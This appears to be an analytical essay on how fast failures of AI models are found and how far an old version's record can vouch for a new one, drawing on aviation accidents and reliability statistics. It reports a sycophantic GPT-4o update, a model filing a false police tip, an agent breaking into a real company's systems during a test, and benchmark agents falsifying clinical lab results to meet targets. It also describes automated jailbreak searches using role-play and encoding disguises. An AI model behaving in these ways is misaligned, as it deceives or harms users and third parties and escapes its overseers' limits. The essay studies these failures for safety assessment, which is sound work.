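A billion independent conversations in one day will probably reveal a fault that occurs once in a hundred million. Such a failure is *exposure-driven* because it depends on how often people use a system, so it appears sooner with more users. But no number of first-day conversations can reveal what happens to someone who talks to the same model every evening for six months. A failure that emerges this way is *time-driven*. It depends on how long something has been going on, so adding users makes it appear little or no sooner.

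The time from a version's release to the correction of a fault has roughly four parts:

T ≈ 1/(p × R) + L + D + C

Here p is the chance that an exposure causes the failure or starts the process that leads to it, and R is the number of exposures a day. L is the time the harm then takes to develop, D the time people need to notice and explain it, and C the time they need to correct it. Suppose p is one in a billion, R is 2.5 billion, L is 180 days, and D and C add up to 30 days. The first term is about ten hours and T is about 210 days. With a thousand times as many users, the first term would fall to 35 seconds, but T would still be about 210 days.

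L can be long because damage builds up in a machine, or because habits and beliefs build up in its users. Sometimes the danger arises only when the conditions in which the system is used change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than the company had seen a year earlier. A good record from mid-2024 would therefore have included relatively few of the conversations that mattered most by 2025. Attackers also need time to find a new version's weaknesses.

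Slow harms appear a little sooner in a larger group of users, because it contains more people who are affected unusually early. Engineers often describe times to failure with the Weibull distribution, in which a number k measures how steeply the risk rises with age. The average time until the first failure among M users is proportional to M^(−1/k). If the risk does not rise with age, k is 1, and the first case appears a million times sooner among a million users than it would with one. If k is 4, it appears only about 32 times sooner. A harm that takes two years to appear in an average user would then appear in someone after about three weeks, but a single case is hard to tell from a coincidence.

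### Cracks in the Comet and at Aloha Airlines

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, 20 months later, one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The operator, BOAC, grounded its Comets. Engineers suspected a fire and made dozens of modifications, and flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British authorities soon withdrew the Comet's airworthiness certificate.

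The cause was metal fatigue. Each time a crew pressurised the cabin, the metal stretched slightly, and cracks grew near openings in the fuselage, where the stress was concentrated. The first aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the second 900. A thousand new Comets making one flight each would have produced about as many flights as either aircraft, but none would have developed dangerous cracks.

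Engineers could speed up this kind of failure in a test, though. At Farnborough in England, they took a Comet that had already made about 1,200 flights, put it in a tank of water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin failed within weeks, after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights in all. In a similar test that De Havilland ran before the crashes, a section of cabin had survived more than 16,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier overloaded that section to check its strength, which made the metal around the weak points more resistant to cracking, so the test badly overstated how long cabins in service would last.

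On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 lost a large part of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. The rushing air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, but the pilots landed with everyone else alive. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, averaging about 24 minutes each. Only one other 737 had made more. US investigators found that the glue between overlapping panels had failed, corrosion had set in and small cracks had grown from many rivet holes. Corrosion continues while an aircraft is parked, so it depends partly on elapsed time, and repeated pressure alone would not have reproduced this failure.

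Boeing had known about problems with the glue for years. It changed the joint on new aircraft in 1972, and in 1987 the FAA ordered inspections of some of the older joints. After the accident, the agency started a wider programme for ageing aircraft. Operators can learn from the oldest and most heavily used aircraft of a type what may happen to the others. All copies of a model version have the same weights, which do not age, so no copy can show in advance what may happen to the rest. The nearest equivalent is the people who have used the product longest, and a developer can learn from them only if it follows the same people over time.

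### Eight years to explain a rudder

Some failures that happen in seconds take years to explain. On 3 March 1991 United Airlines Flight 585, a 737, rolled over on its approach to Colorado Springs and crashed, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reported in 1992 that it could not determine the cause. On 8 September 1994 USAir Flight 427, also a 737, rolled and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing 132.

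Neither aircraft's flight recorder had logged the rudder's position, and the one on the United aircraft had logged only five types of measurement. In June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 also rolled without warning, but its crew regained control, so investigators could interview the pilots and examine an intact aircraft. Later that year, engineers sent hot hydraulic fluid into a very cold valve from a 737's rudder controls. The valve jammed in a way that could move the rudder opposite to the pilots' command, and the jam left no marks. The NTSB published its conclusion about Flight 427 in March 1999, eight years after the first crash and four and a half after the second. The FAA ordered a redesign of the rudder controls in 2002 and gave airlines six years to install it.

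More flights would probably have caused the first crash sooner, but most of the delay after 1991 came from D, the time needed for diagnosis. The National Academies point out that changing certified flight software to record more data is expensive, so designers need to decide early what to record. AI developers can change their logging much more easily, though they can't log a conversation after it has ended. A log of the full conversation already contains more of what happened than either 737's recorder did.

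### Four failures of AI models

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that proved *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers pleased users even when that was bad for them. The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release the next day and realised by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

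The model's sycophancy became clear after two days of full use, which supports the case for learning from heavy use. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead.

But flattery is easy to see in a single answer, so this was mostly an exposure-driven failure. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users can rate answers immediately but may need months to discover that following them was a mistake. A model that flattered more mildly might have pleased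 people just as much and stayed in service.

Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025 took longer to find. They were in the software and hardware that run the Claude models and did not affect the weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer answers more often than it should have. A status report quoted by Willison (2025) dates the first bug to 5 August. It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, then more from 29 August, until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company had identified the causes of all the problems and put fixes in place by 12 September.

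Thousands of bad answers had probably appeared within hours, and some users complained in early August. But Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company started investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

A bug that slightly raises the complaint rate can take weeks to detect, however many people use the system. Suppose, for illustration, that complaints per user typically vary by 10% from day to day because of holidays, news and new features that affect everyone, and that a bug raises them by 4%. More users make each day's figure more exact but don't reduce this shared variation. Averaging over D days reduces it to 10%/√D if the days vary independently, so it takes 25 days for the bug's effect to be twice the remaining variation.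 A developer could avoid most of the wait by sending the live product the same test questions every hour and comparing the answers.

The third failure was a false report to the police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the page's form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms.

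Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective saw it or could complain about it. Someone who read the transcript on 19 July could have found the failure then, so only its discovery was slow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The company is changing its training to make such cases less likely, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so that part of the remedy will reach users in new versions.

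### Long relationships with GPT-4o

Harm from long relationships with a chatbot is the closest parallel to the Comet's fatigue cracks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. By spring 2025, journalists were describing people who had developed delusions over weeks or months of conversation with ChatGPT. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and three days later it released GPT-5.

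Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and had come to confide in it. OpenAI said at the time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

It is hard to tell from individual cases how much harm the model caused. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 63,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, there would be about 630 more deaths, too few to notice in the total. More users would increase both figures in the same proportion. Researchers need to compare similar people who use a chatbot differently, and follow them for long enough to detect a difference.

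In a trial published in March 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Doubling the number of participants would have made the four-week results more precise, but it would not have shown what happens in the sixth month. The trial lasted as long as Gemini 4 Argon's entire time as flagship.

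Developers could speed up part of this research, as the Farnborough engineers did with the Comet. A program that simulates a user can exchange thousands of messages with a model in a day, which would show whether the model's safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. But a simulated user cannot become lonely or lose touch with friends, so such a test may be as poor a guide to real use as de Havilland's test of a strengthened cabin was.

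### Which failures came to light in time?

The table compares the four failures with the time each version spent as flagship. It also includes an incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real company's systems during a test. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation, but the test was connected to the internet by mistake.

| Failure | From release to detection | From start of failure to detection | From start of failure to correction | Time as flagship | Still the flagship when found? |
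|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 3 days | 3 days | 5 days | 5 days, until its withdrawal | Yes |
| Serving bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 | about 3 months | about 3 weeks | 30 days for the first bug | about 130 days | Yes |
| Harm from long use of GPT-4o | 12–15 months | unclear | unclear | 15 months under one name, about 10 weeks per update | The latest update was, earlier ones were not |
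| False police tip, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 months | 72 days | training changes announced after 83 days | unclear | Unclear, but still in service |
| Break-in during a test, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 7 months | 6 months, when Anthropic stopped such tests | 70 days | No, it had had three successors |

Only the first two failures clearly came to light while the affected version was current. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip, longer than the 57 days that recent versions of Opus spent as the flagship on average. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months, so an Opus version may no longer be the flagship by the time a report describes it. Anthropic has started to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often.

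Finding a fault late matters less if the fault is outside the model's weights. Bugs in Anthropic's serving systems affected Claude Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, which the company had released over a span of more than a year. Fixing the servers helped all three models, and the lesson remained useful after they were retired.

GPT-4o is harder to classify because its name covered several versions. OpenAI released five major updates in the year after its launch, each with new training. Someone who used ChatGPT for seven months in that period would have talked to about three or four versions. If that person came to harm, the cause could have been one version, a trait all the versions shared, or the length of the relationship.

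### Studying a model after its replacement

Defenders of frequent releases can reply that a developer could keep a version's conversations and weights and study harms that appear slowly after the version is replaced. Aviation offers some support for this, since engineers found the Comet's fatigue problem after the aircraft had stopped carrying passengers, and the improved Comet 4 entered service in 1958.

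Anthropic found old failures this way. It began reviewing cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026 and dates the earliest incidents found in that review to April. One of the models involved was Opus 4.7, which had been replaced as flagship in May. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says this first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the Opus 4.6 case from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

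Those transcripts came mostly from tests and training. Customers' conversations are more private, and a researcher studying slow harm has to connect them with what later happened to the person. Aviation's public database of voluntary reports presents a similar difficulty, because NASA removes identifying details before publishing them, which the National Academies say can make it hard to examine a specific incident.

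Transcripts also record only what a model did, while researchers often need to know what it would have done if the user, instructions or stored memories had been different. A developer that has kept the weights can test this. Outsiders can test it only while the model is available, and only on the versions the developer offers. OpenAI's API kept GPT-4o after ChatGPT dropped it, but the dated versions there are from May, August and November 2024, so they don't include the flattering update of April 2025.

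Withdrawing a version after 60 days also prevents anyone from finding out what six months of use would have done to its users. Researchers could in theory recruit volunteers to use a stored model for that long, but they would struggle to justify it if they already suspected harm. They could instead study the few people who stay with an old version, but those people may not be representative because they chose to stay. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025 after users who liked its warmth asked for it, and their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Such feedback can miss slow harm, because the people affected may not yet know about it.

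Frequent replacement might still prevent some slow harms, but only if the new version behaves differently with the same users. Airlines discard certain engine parts after a fixed number of flights, which removes any cracks before they can become dangerous, whereas any damage from a chatbot builds up in the user's habits and beliefs, and perhaps in what the product has stored about the user. The next version starts with the same user and often the same memories. OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

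## How far does an old version's record count for a new one?

On the day a developer releases a new version, its predecessor may have handled billions of conversations, while the new one has handled few outside the company. An assessor who wants to use the old record as evidence about the new version needs a *no-worse claim*, which is a claim, held with a stated confidence, that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Regulators of medical devices and railways already accept arguments of this kind. But Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found no formal account of what such a claim implies, so they worked one out in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

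They consider an old system and a new one that do the same job for the same users. Let p_A be the old system's failure probability per exposure, p_B the new one's, and c the assessor's confidence that p_B is no higher than p_A. Suppose first that long use has established p_A exactly. With probability c the new system is no worse, so it fails with probability p_A at most. With probability 1 − c it is worse, and because the claim puts no limit on how much worse, the most cautious assumption is that it fails every time. Together these give

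worst-case expected p_B = c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

The table applies this to an old version that fails once in 10,000 exposures. The first column of results gives the bound before anyone has used the new version, and the others show how failure-free use reduces it.

| Confidence c | Before any use | After 10 uses | After 100 uses | After 1,000 uses | After 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
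| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.0038 | 0.00049 | 0.00014 | 0.000104 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.00045 | 0.00014 | 0.000104 | 0.000100 |
| 0.999 | 0.0011 | 0.00014 | 0.000104 | 0.000100 | 0.000100 |

Before a new version has been used, the bound on its failure probability depends far more on doubt about whether it is worse than the old version than on the old version's record. If the old version failed once in 10,000 exposures, even an assessor who is 99.9% sure that the new one is no worse gets a bound 11 times the old version's failure probability. A longer record hardly helps. At 90% confidence, the bound would fall from 0.10009 to 0.10000 if the old version had failed only once in a billion exposures.

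A very high c is also hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had assigned it a value. For a bug fix they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since repairs improve software more often than they harm it. A developer could also estimate c from its own history, using the formula given earlier for successive products. Twelve updates that were all no worse than their predecessors would support a c of about 0.93. A c of 0.999 would need 998 such updates, which would take about 156 years at the recent pace of one Opus version every 57 days.

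### Why a little use helps so much

The bound is so severe before release because the worst case is a system that fails every time. No developer would release such a system, and a single success rules it out. After n uses without a failure, the worst case is a system with a failure probability of roughly 1/n, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system could plausibly have survived so far. Doubt about the change then adds only about (1 − c)/(2.7n) to the expected failure probability. With c at 0.9 and p_A at one in 10,000, the added amount falls to the level of p_A after about 370 uses.

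How quickly AI developers can collect such evidence depends on how many uses count as independent trials. If the old version failed once in a billion exposures, the new one would need about 37 million failure-free uses to reach the same point. ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would supply them in 21 minutes if every message were an independent trial and someone noticed every failure. But in the earlier illustration, ten billion conversations over 60 days counted as only ten million independent ones. At that rate, collecting 37 million would take about seven months, longer than most leading versions remain the flagship.

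Users also bear the risk while this evidence accumulates, but a developer can limit that risk by releasing the version in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", which bases each stage of deployment on the failure-free operation that assessors can already predict. This limits the early risk, and safe operation then strengthens the predictions for later stages.

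In practice nobody knows p_A exactly. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is below 0.001 and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The two doubts add up, so the bound before use is 0.111. Even complete certainty that the new system is no worse leaves the bound at 0.011, because the old system may be much worse than 0.001 and the new one could be just as bad. With c at 0.9, ten failure-free uses lower the bound from 0.111 to 0.0051, and 1,000 lower it to 0.00104. No amount of further use brings it below 0.001, because the new system may be exactly as bad as the old one, and the assessor has not said that the old one might be any better than 0.001.

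To get below that floor, the assessor has to give some probability to the old system being much better. If the assessor assigns a 50% probability to the old system having no relevant faults, 10,000 failure-free uses of the new system lower the bound to 0.000037. For a chatbot, such a belief is plausible only for failures that the surrounding product makes impossible, such as an unauthorised payment by a model that has no way to pay.

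### A certain improvement can still mislead

Littlewood and colleagues proved that it is optimistic to treat a new version as if it were the old one, even when the assessor is completely sure that the new version is no worse. Treating it this way means starting from the same beliefs about its failure probability, called a *prior distribution*, and updating them as tests come in.

Suppose, for example, that the old version is equally likely to be good, failing once in 100,000 exposures, or bad, failing once in 100. The assessor assumes the same two possibilities for the new version, then sees it complete 1,000 exposures without a failure. A bad version would almost certainly have failed by then, so the new version's expected failure probability falls to about one in 96,000.

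But suppose the developer's changes would have left a good version as it was and improved a bad one to one failure in 1,000 exposures. The new version is then certain to be no worse than the old, but a clean test is less informative, because a version with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing the same test. After a clean result, the expected failure probability is about one in 3,600, or 27 times what the shortcut gives.

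In the paper's example, the old system's failure probability averages about one in 1,000, with a continuous range of possible values. After 10,000 failure-free uses of a new system that is certainly no worse, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000138, while the shortcut gives 0.000083. After 100,000 uses, the worst case is about three times the shortcut's figure.

AI development may well produce this pattern, because developers tend to fix the faults that are easiest to find in testing. A new version may pass the same tests more often than the old one mainly because its remaining faults are too rare for those tests to find.

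### When the old record saves new testing

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue against judging each version only on its own record. They call it "too Draconian" to refuse evidence from a slightly different system, as one major industrial standard does. They argue that small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, and that the hard part is saying how much less relevant the old evidence becomes.

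Their example, with figures from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, concerns a company that has driven its self-driving cars in one city and wants to deploy them in another. The company wants 95% confidence that the rate of fatal events in the new city is below one in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. It starts with 90% confidence that the cars meet a much stricter target in each city, and 95% confidence that the second city is no more dangerous for them than the first. The same mathematics applies if the car changes instead of the city. Their formula gives these requirements:

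| Failure-free miles before the change | Failure-free miles needed after it |
|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 76 million |
| Almost none | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

With 460 million old miles, the company could cut its new driving by more than three quarters compared with ignoring them. But it would have to be very sure that the new city was no more dangerous. If it were only 80% sure, it would need at least 87 million new miles however many it had driven before, so it would do better to ignore the old record.

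In the last row, 10 billion safe miles leave the company worse off than none, which looks paradoxical. The company has admitted a 5% chance that the change made things worse, but has not said in which circumstances. On the most cautious reading, that whole chance falls on cars that were extremely safe before and now just miss the requirement. Every additional safe mile in the first city makes it more likely that the cars were extremely safe there, but gives no evidence about whether they still are.

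Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a contrived belief. When the result depends on it, they advise assessors to check whether they have left out evidence that would exclude it. The belief is partly reasonable, though, because if versions differ in quality partly by luck, an exceptionally good one is more likely than an average one to have a worse successor.

### What makes an improvement believable

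How much the old record helps therefore depends on why the assessor expects the new version to be no worse. The strongest argument that Salako and colleagues consider applies when the new version is the old system with a safety monitor added. If the monitor can only block actions, the combined system does harm only where the old system would have too. It therefore can't be worse at preventing that harm, whatever the old failure probability was, unless adding the monitor introduced a new fault.

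For a chatbot, this is a reason to add a filter and leave the weights unchanged, rather than retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests. Retraining may alter the model's answers to unrelated requests, so it can introduce new failures as well as remove old ones. A filter may wrongly block harmless answers, but an assessor can count that as a separate kind of failure.

Stress tests can also support a no-worse claim. Testers use the same kinds of input that occur in service but include more of the dangerous kinds, so the system should fail less often in service than in the tests. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, is similar, but the argument works only if the testers' requests of each kind are at least as difficult as users' requests.

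A better development process gives weaker support, because a process that usually produces better versions can still produce a worse one. The new version may have turned out unusually badly, or the old one unusually well. Most AI developers' claims about a new model have to rest partly on the argument that the process is better, since each training run changes so much at once.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can give both versions the same requests, which limits how much worse the new one could be. Suppose a developer replays 300,000 stored requests and finds none where the new version fails but the old one succeeded. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that such cases make up less than one in 100,000 requests, so p_B exceeds p_A by less than that.

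Someone still has to judge the answers. Replay tests single answers better than long conversations, because a stored conversation contains the user's replies to the old version, and the user might have responded differently to the new one. Replay also covers only the uses that people had already found for the old version.

### Averaging over versions or discounting old ones

A *hierarchical model* uses the records of many earlier versions at once. The assessor treats each version's failure probability as a random draw from one distribution, estimates that distribution from the records, and uses it as the starting point for the next version. Littlewood and colleagues note that nuclear engineers have used models of this type. Once the new version has n independent exposures of its own, the estimate of its failure probability is approximately

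(K × average rate of earlier versions + n × rate observed in the new version) ÷ (K + n)

where K is the number of trials of the new version that the old records are worth. In the earlier illustration, the records of twenty versions were worth 1.9 million independent conversations with the next one. The new version's own record would therefore count for more than all the earlier ones after about eleven days, at ten million independent conversations every 60 days.

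This method avoids the extreme pessimism of the no-worse bound because it uses past releases to estimate how much versions usually differ. But that variation is hard to estimate from a few releases, as the students' programs showed. The basic model also treats versions as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for evidence that a developer has fixed a particular fault, and it will give misleading results if failures become steadily more or less common as AI models grow more capable.

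A simpler method is to count each old exposure as a fraction δ of a new one. Medical statisticians sometimes do this when they reuse data from earlier trials, and call it a power prior. If neither version has failed, the upper limit on the new version's failure probability is about 3/(n_new + δ × n_old). If δ is 0.01, the old version's clean record of ten million independent conversations would count as 100,000, and the limit on release day would be about one in 33,000.

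If the discount applies again at every release, a version two releases back counts for δ², the one before it for δ³, and so on. If all versions were used equally, the earlier ones together can never count for more than δ/(1 − δ) times the record of one, however many there are. At δ = 0.5, a hundred earlier versions count for slightly less than one full record. No such discount applies to an aircraft type's record while its design stays the same.

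With a fixed fraction, a long enough old record can overcome any discount. If ten billion independent conversations replaced the ten million, the limit would fall to one in 33 million, although nobody would have learned anything more about the change. The no-worse bound avoids this problem because doubt about the change soon dominates. The hierarchical model avoids it because the spread between versions caps K, however many exposures the old versions have.

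A worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* also suggests that the right fraction varies. In it, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and difficult situations fall from 14% of the total to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios is 0.844 without the winter record and 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 add about as much confidence as 120 more summer scenarios would, but the benefit levels off, so another 1,000 would add less. The car's software stays the same throughout, and the old record should probably count for less when an AI model has been retrained.

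### When people use the new version differently

The no-worse bound assumes that people use the new system as they used the old one. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics also applies when a system stays the same and moves to an environment that engineers believe is no more demanding. As a warning, they cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the unit's software, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch.

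A new AI version usually changes both the system and its use, so an assessor needs to show both that the new version is no worse at the old work and that the new work is no more likely to cause failures. If the assessor is 95% confident in each claim, confidence that both are true may be as low as 90%. The second claim is particularly doubtful because people tend to give harder work to a more capable model.

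The work that models can do is changing quickly. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less certain.

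At this pace, the horizon grows by about 43% in the 57 days that recent Opus versions spent as the flagship, and tenfold in a year. If the tasks people assign grew at the same rate, it would be like the average airline flight going from two hours to twenty within a year. If each step has the same small chance of failure, a task with twice as many steps is about twice as likely to fail. With tasks growing this fast, a new version would need about 30% fewer failures per step than the last one to be as reliable per task, and a version released a year later would need 90% fewer.

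Use may not change that fast, because time horizons measure what agents can do on software tests, not what people ask them to do. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tests greatly exaggerate what agents achieve in real work. For September 2026, Naam compares an extrapolation from benchmark scores, which gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google that work out to about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

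Naam's figures describe the tasks at which agents succeed, but people can also assign them tasks that are too long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more direct evidence of changing use. It reports that the company's researchers were giving agents "increasingly complex tasks" and that the agents were succeeding more often. Those researchers probably change their habits faster than most customers do. Still, their case shows that a higher success rate does not settle the matter, since the remaining failures may do more damage.

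An assessor can correct for task length by measuring failures per hour of work instead of per task. But the old version's record still provides no evidence about kinds of work that version never did, such as running unattended overnight with access to a company's accounts. Similarly, the record of earlier 737s could provide no evidence about MCAS, which they did not have.

The assessor can still carry over part of the record by separating familiar uses from new ones. Suppose 99% of the new version's tasks are of kinds that its predecessor handled, and the assessor has good reason to expect no more than one failure in a billion on them. The other 1% are of new kinds, and tests before release have ruled out only failure probabilities above one in 1,000. The upper limit on the failure probability across all tasks is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the new kinds. Ten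 times as many tests of the new kinds without a failure would lower that limit to about one in a million, while a record ten times as long on the familiar tasks would barely change it.

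## Do successive AI models fail in the same ways?

Two versions of a model can fail equally often without failing on the same requests. If each fails on 1% of requests and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one request in 10,000. The old version's failure rate would then be a good guide to the new one's, but a list of the old version's failures would be almost useless for predicting which requests the new one will fail on. Studies of successive models suggest that failure rates and broad types of weakness tend to persist from one version to the next, while many particular failures do not.

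### Old attacks rarely work on new models

Google has published the weights of its Gemma models, so researchers can still test every generation. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search to attack four of these models, released between 2024 and 2026. The search starts from 400 harmful requests and disguises them, for example as role-play or in a simple code. It keeps the best attack it finds for each combination of strategy, code and type of harm, and builds new attacks from those. An attack succeeds if a small language model judges that the target answered and that the answer was harmful. Mitra ran the search three times against each model and then tried the resulting attacks on the other three models.

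| Model | Success of attacks developed against it | Success of attacks developed against other generations | Success of the undisguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | between 1.4% and 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

Attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked on it 33.7% of the time but on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time, so at most about 7% of the successful attacks also worked on Gemma 4. On both models, attacks developed against a different model did worse than the original, undisguised requests. This comparison is rough because the attacks and the requests contain different mixes of harm, but it suggests that many of the disguises exploited the quirks of one model.

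Google may have fixed some of the old faults, but fixes cannot explain the whole pattern, because attacks developed against the newer models also rarely worked on Gemma 1, which was released before those attacks existed. Retraining probably removed many weak points and created others.

The types of harm that were easiest to obtain changed less between generations than the attacks that worked. Cybercrime was the easiest type to obtain from Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, with success rates of 70% and 47%. The rate rose to 83% for Gemma 3, then fell to 2% for Gemma 4. A tester who knew about this weakness in Gemma 1 would have been right to look for it in the next two generations, though few of the old attacks would have found it. The same tester might have missed a new problem in Gemma 3, where the success rate for misinformation rose from 17% to 80%.

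The study made only three runs per model, and success rates against Gemma 2 ranged from 10% to 31%. Every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than every run against Gemma 2, but with so few runs, two equally safe models would show no overlap one time in ten. A larger judge agreed with only 34 of the 46 verdicts of harm it reviewed. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, and from Gemma 3 on they could process images, so the study cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

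The results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Mitra first counted every answer that was not a refusal, and on that measure 44–52% of borrowed attacks worked on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3. Both models often answered disguised requests, but most of those answers gave the attacker nothing dangerous.

### Newer models are not always safer

An AI agent may also cause harm when nobody asks it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) tested agents on 40 tasks in which breaking a rule would help them reach a target. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Minimax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Each task came in two wordings, one demanding the result and the other only encouraging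 it. Four language models scored the agents' actions, and a run counted as misconduct if the typical score indicated an intentional violation.

The researchers then ran older models from nine product families on the same tasks.

| Versions compared | Misconduct, older version | Misconduct, newer version | Change in percentage points | Clear of sampling noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | Yes |
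| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | Yes |
| Qwen 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | No |
| Kimi K2 0905 and K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | No |
| GLM 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | No |
| Minimax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | No |
| Qwen 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | No |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | No |

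Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are too large to be plausibly explained by sampling noise. However, the average violation became clearly less severe in GLM, Minimax and Gemini Pro. The tasks were artificial and no human checked the scores, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in real work.

The table still gives a rough idea of how confident an assessor can be in a no-worse claim when they know only that a version is newer. Five successes in nine would support a confidence of about 0.55, by the formula used earlier for successive products. If only the two clear rises count as failures, the figure is 0.73. Both are far below the 0.9 or 0.99 that would make an old record really useful.

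Model families with high misconduct rates in the older version mostly had high rates in the newer one, and the correlation between the two versions' rates is about 0.8. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only nine pairs, and it falls to about 0.6 without Claude. If 0.8 were the correlation between any two versions in a family, twenty versions would count as only 1.2 independent trials of the developer's process.

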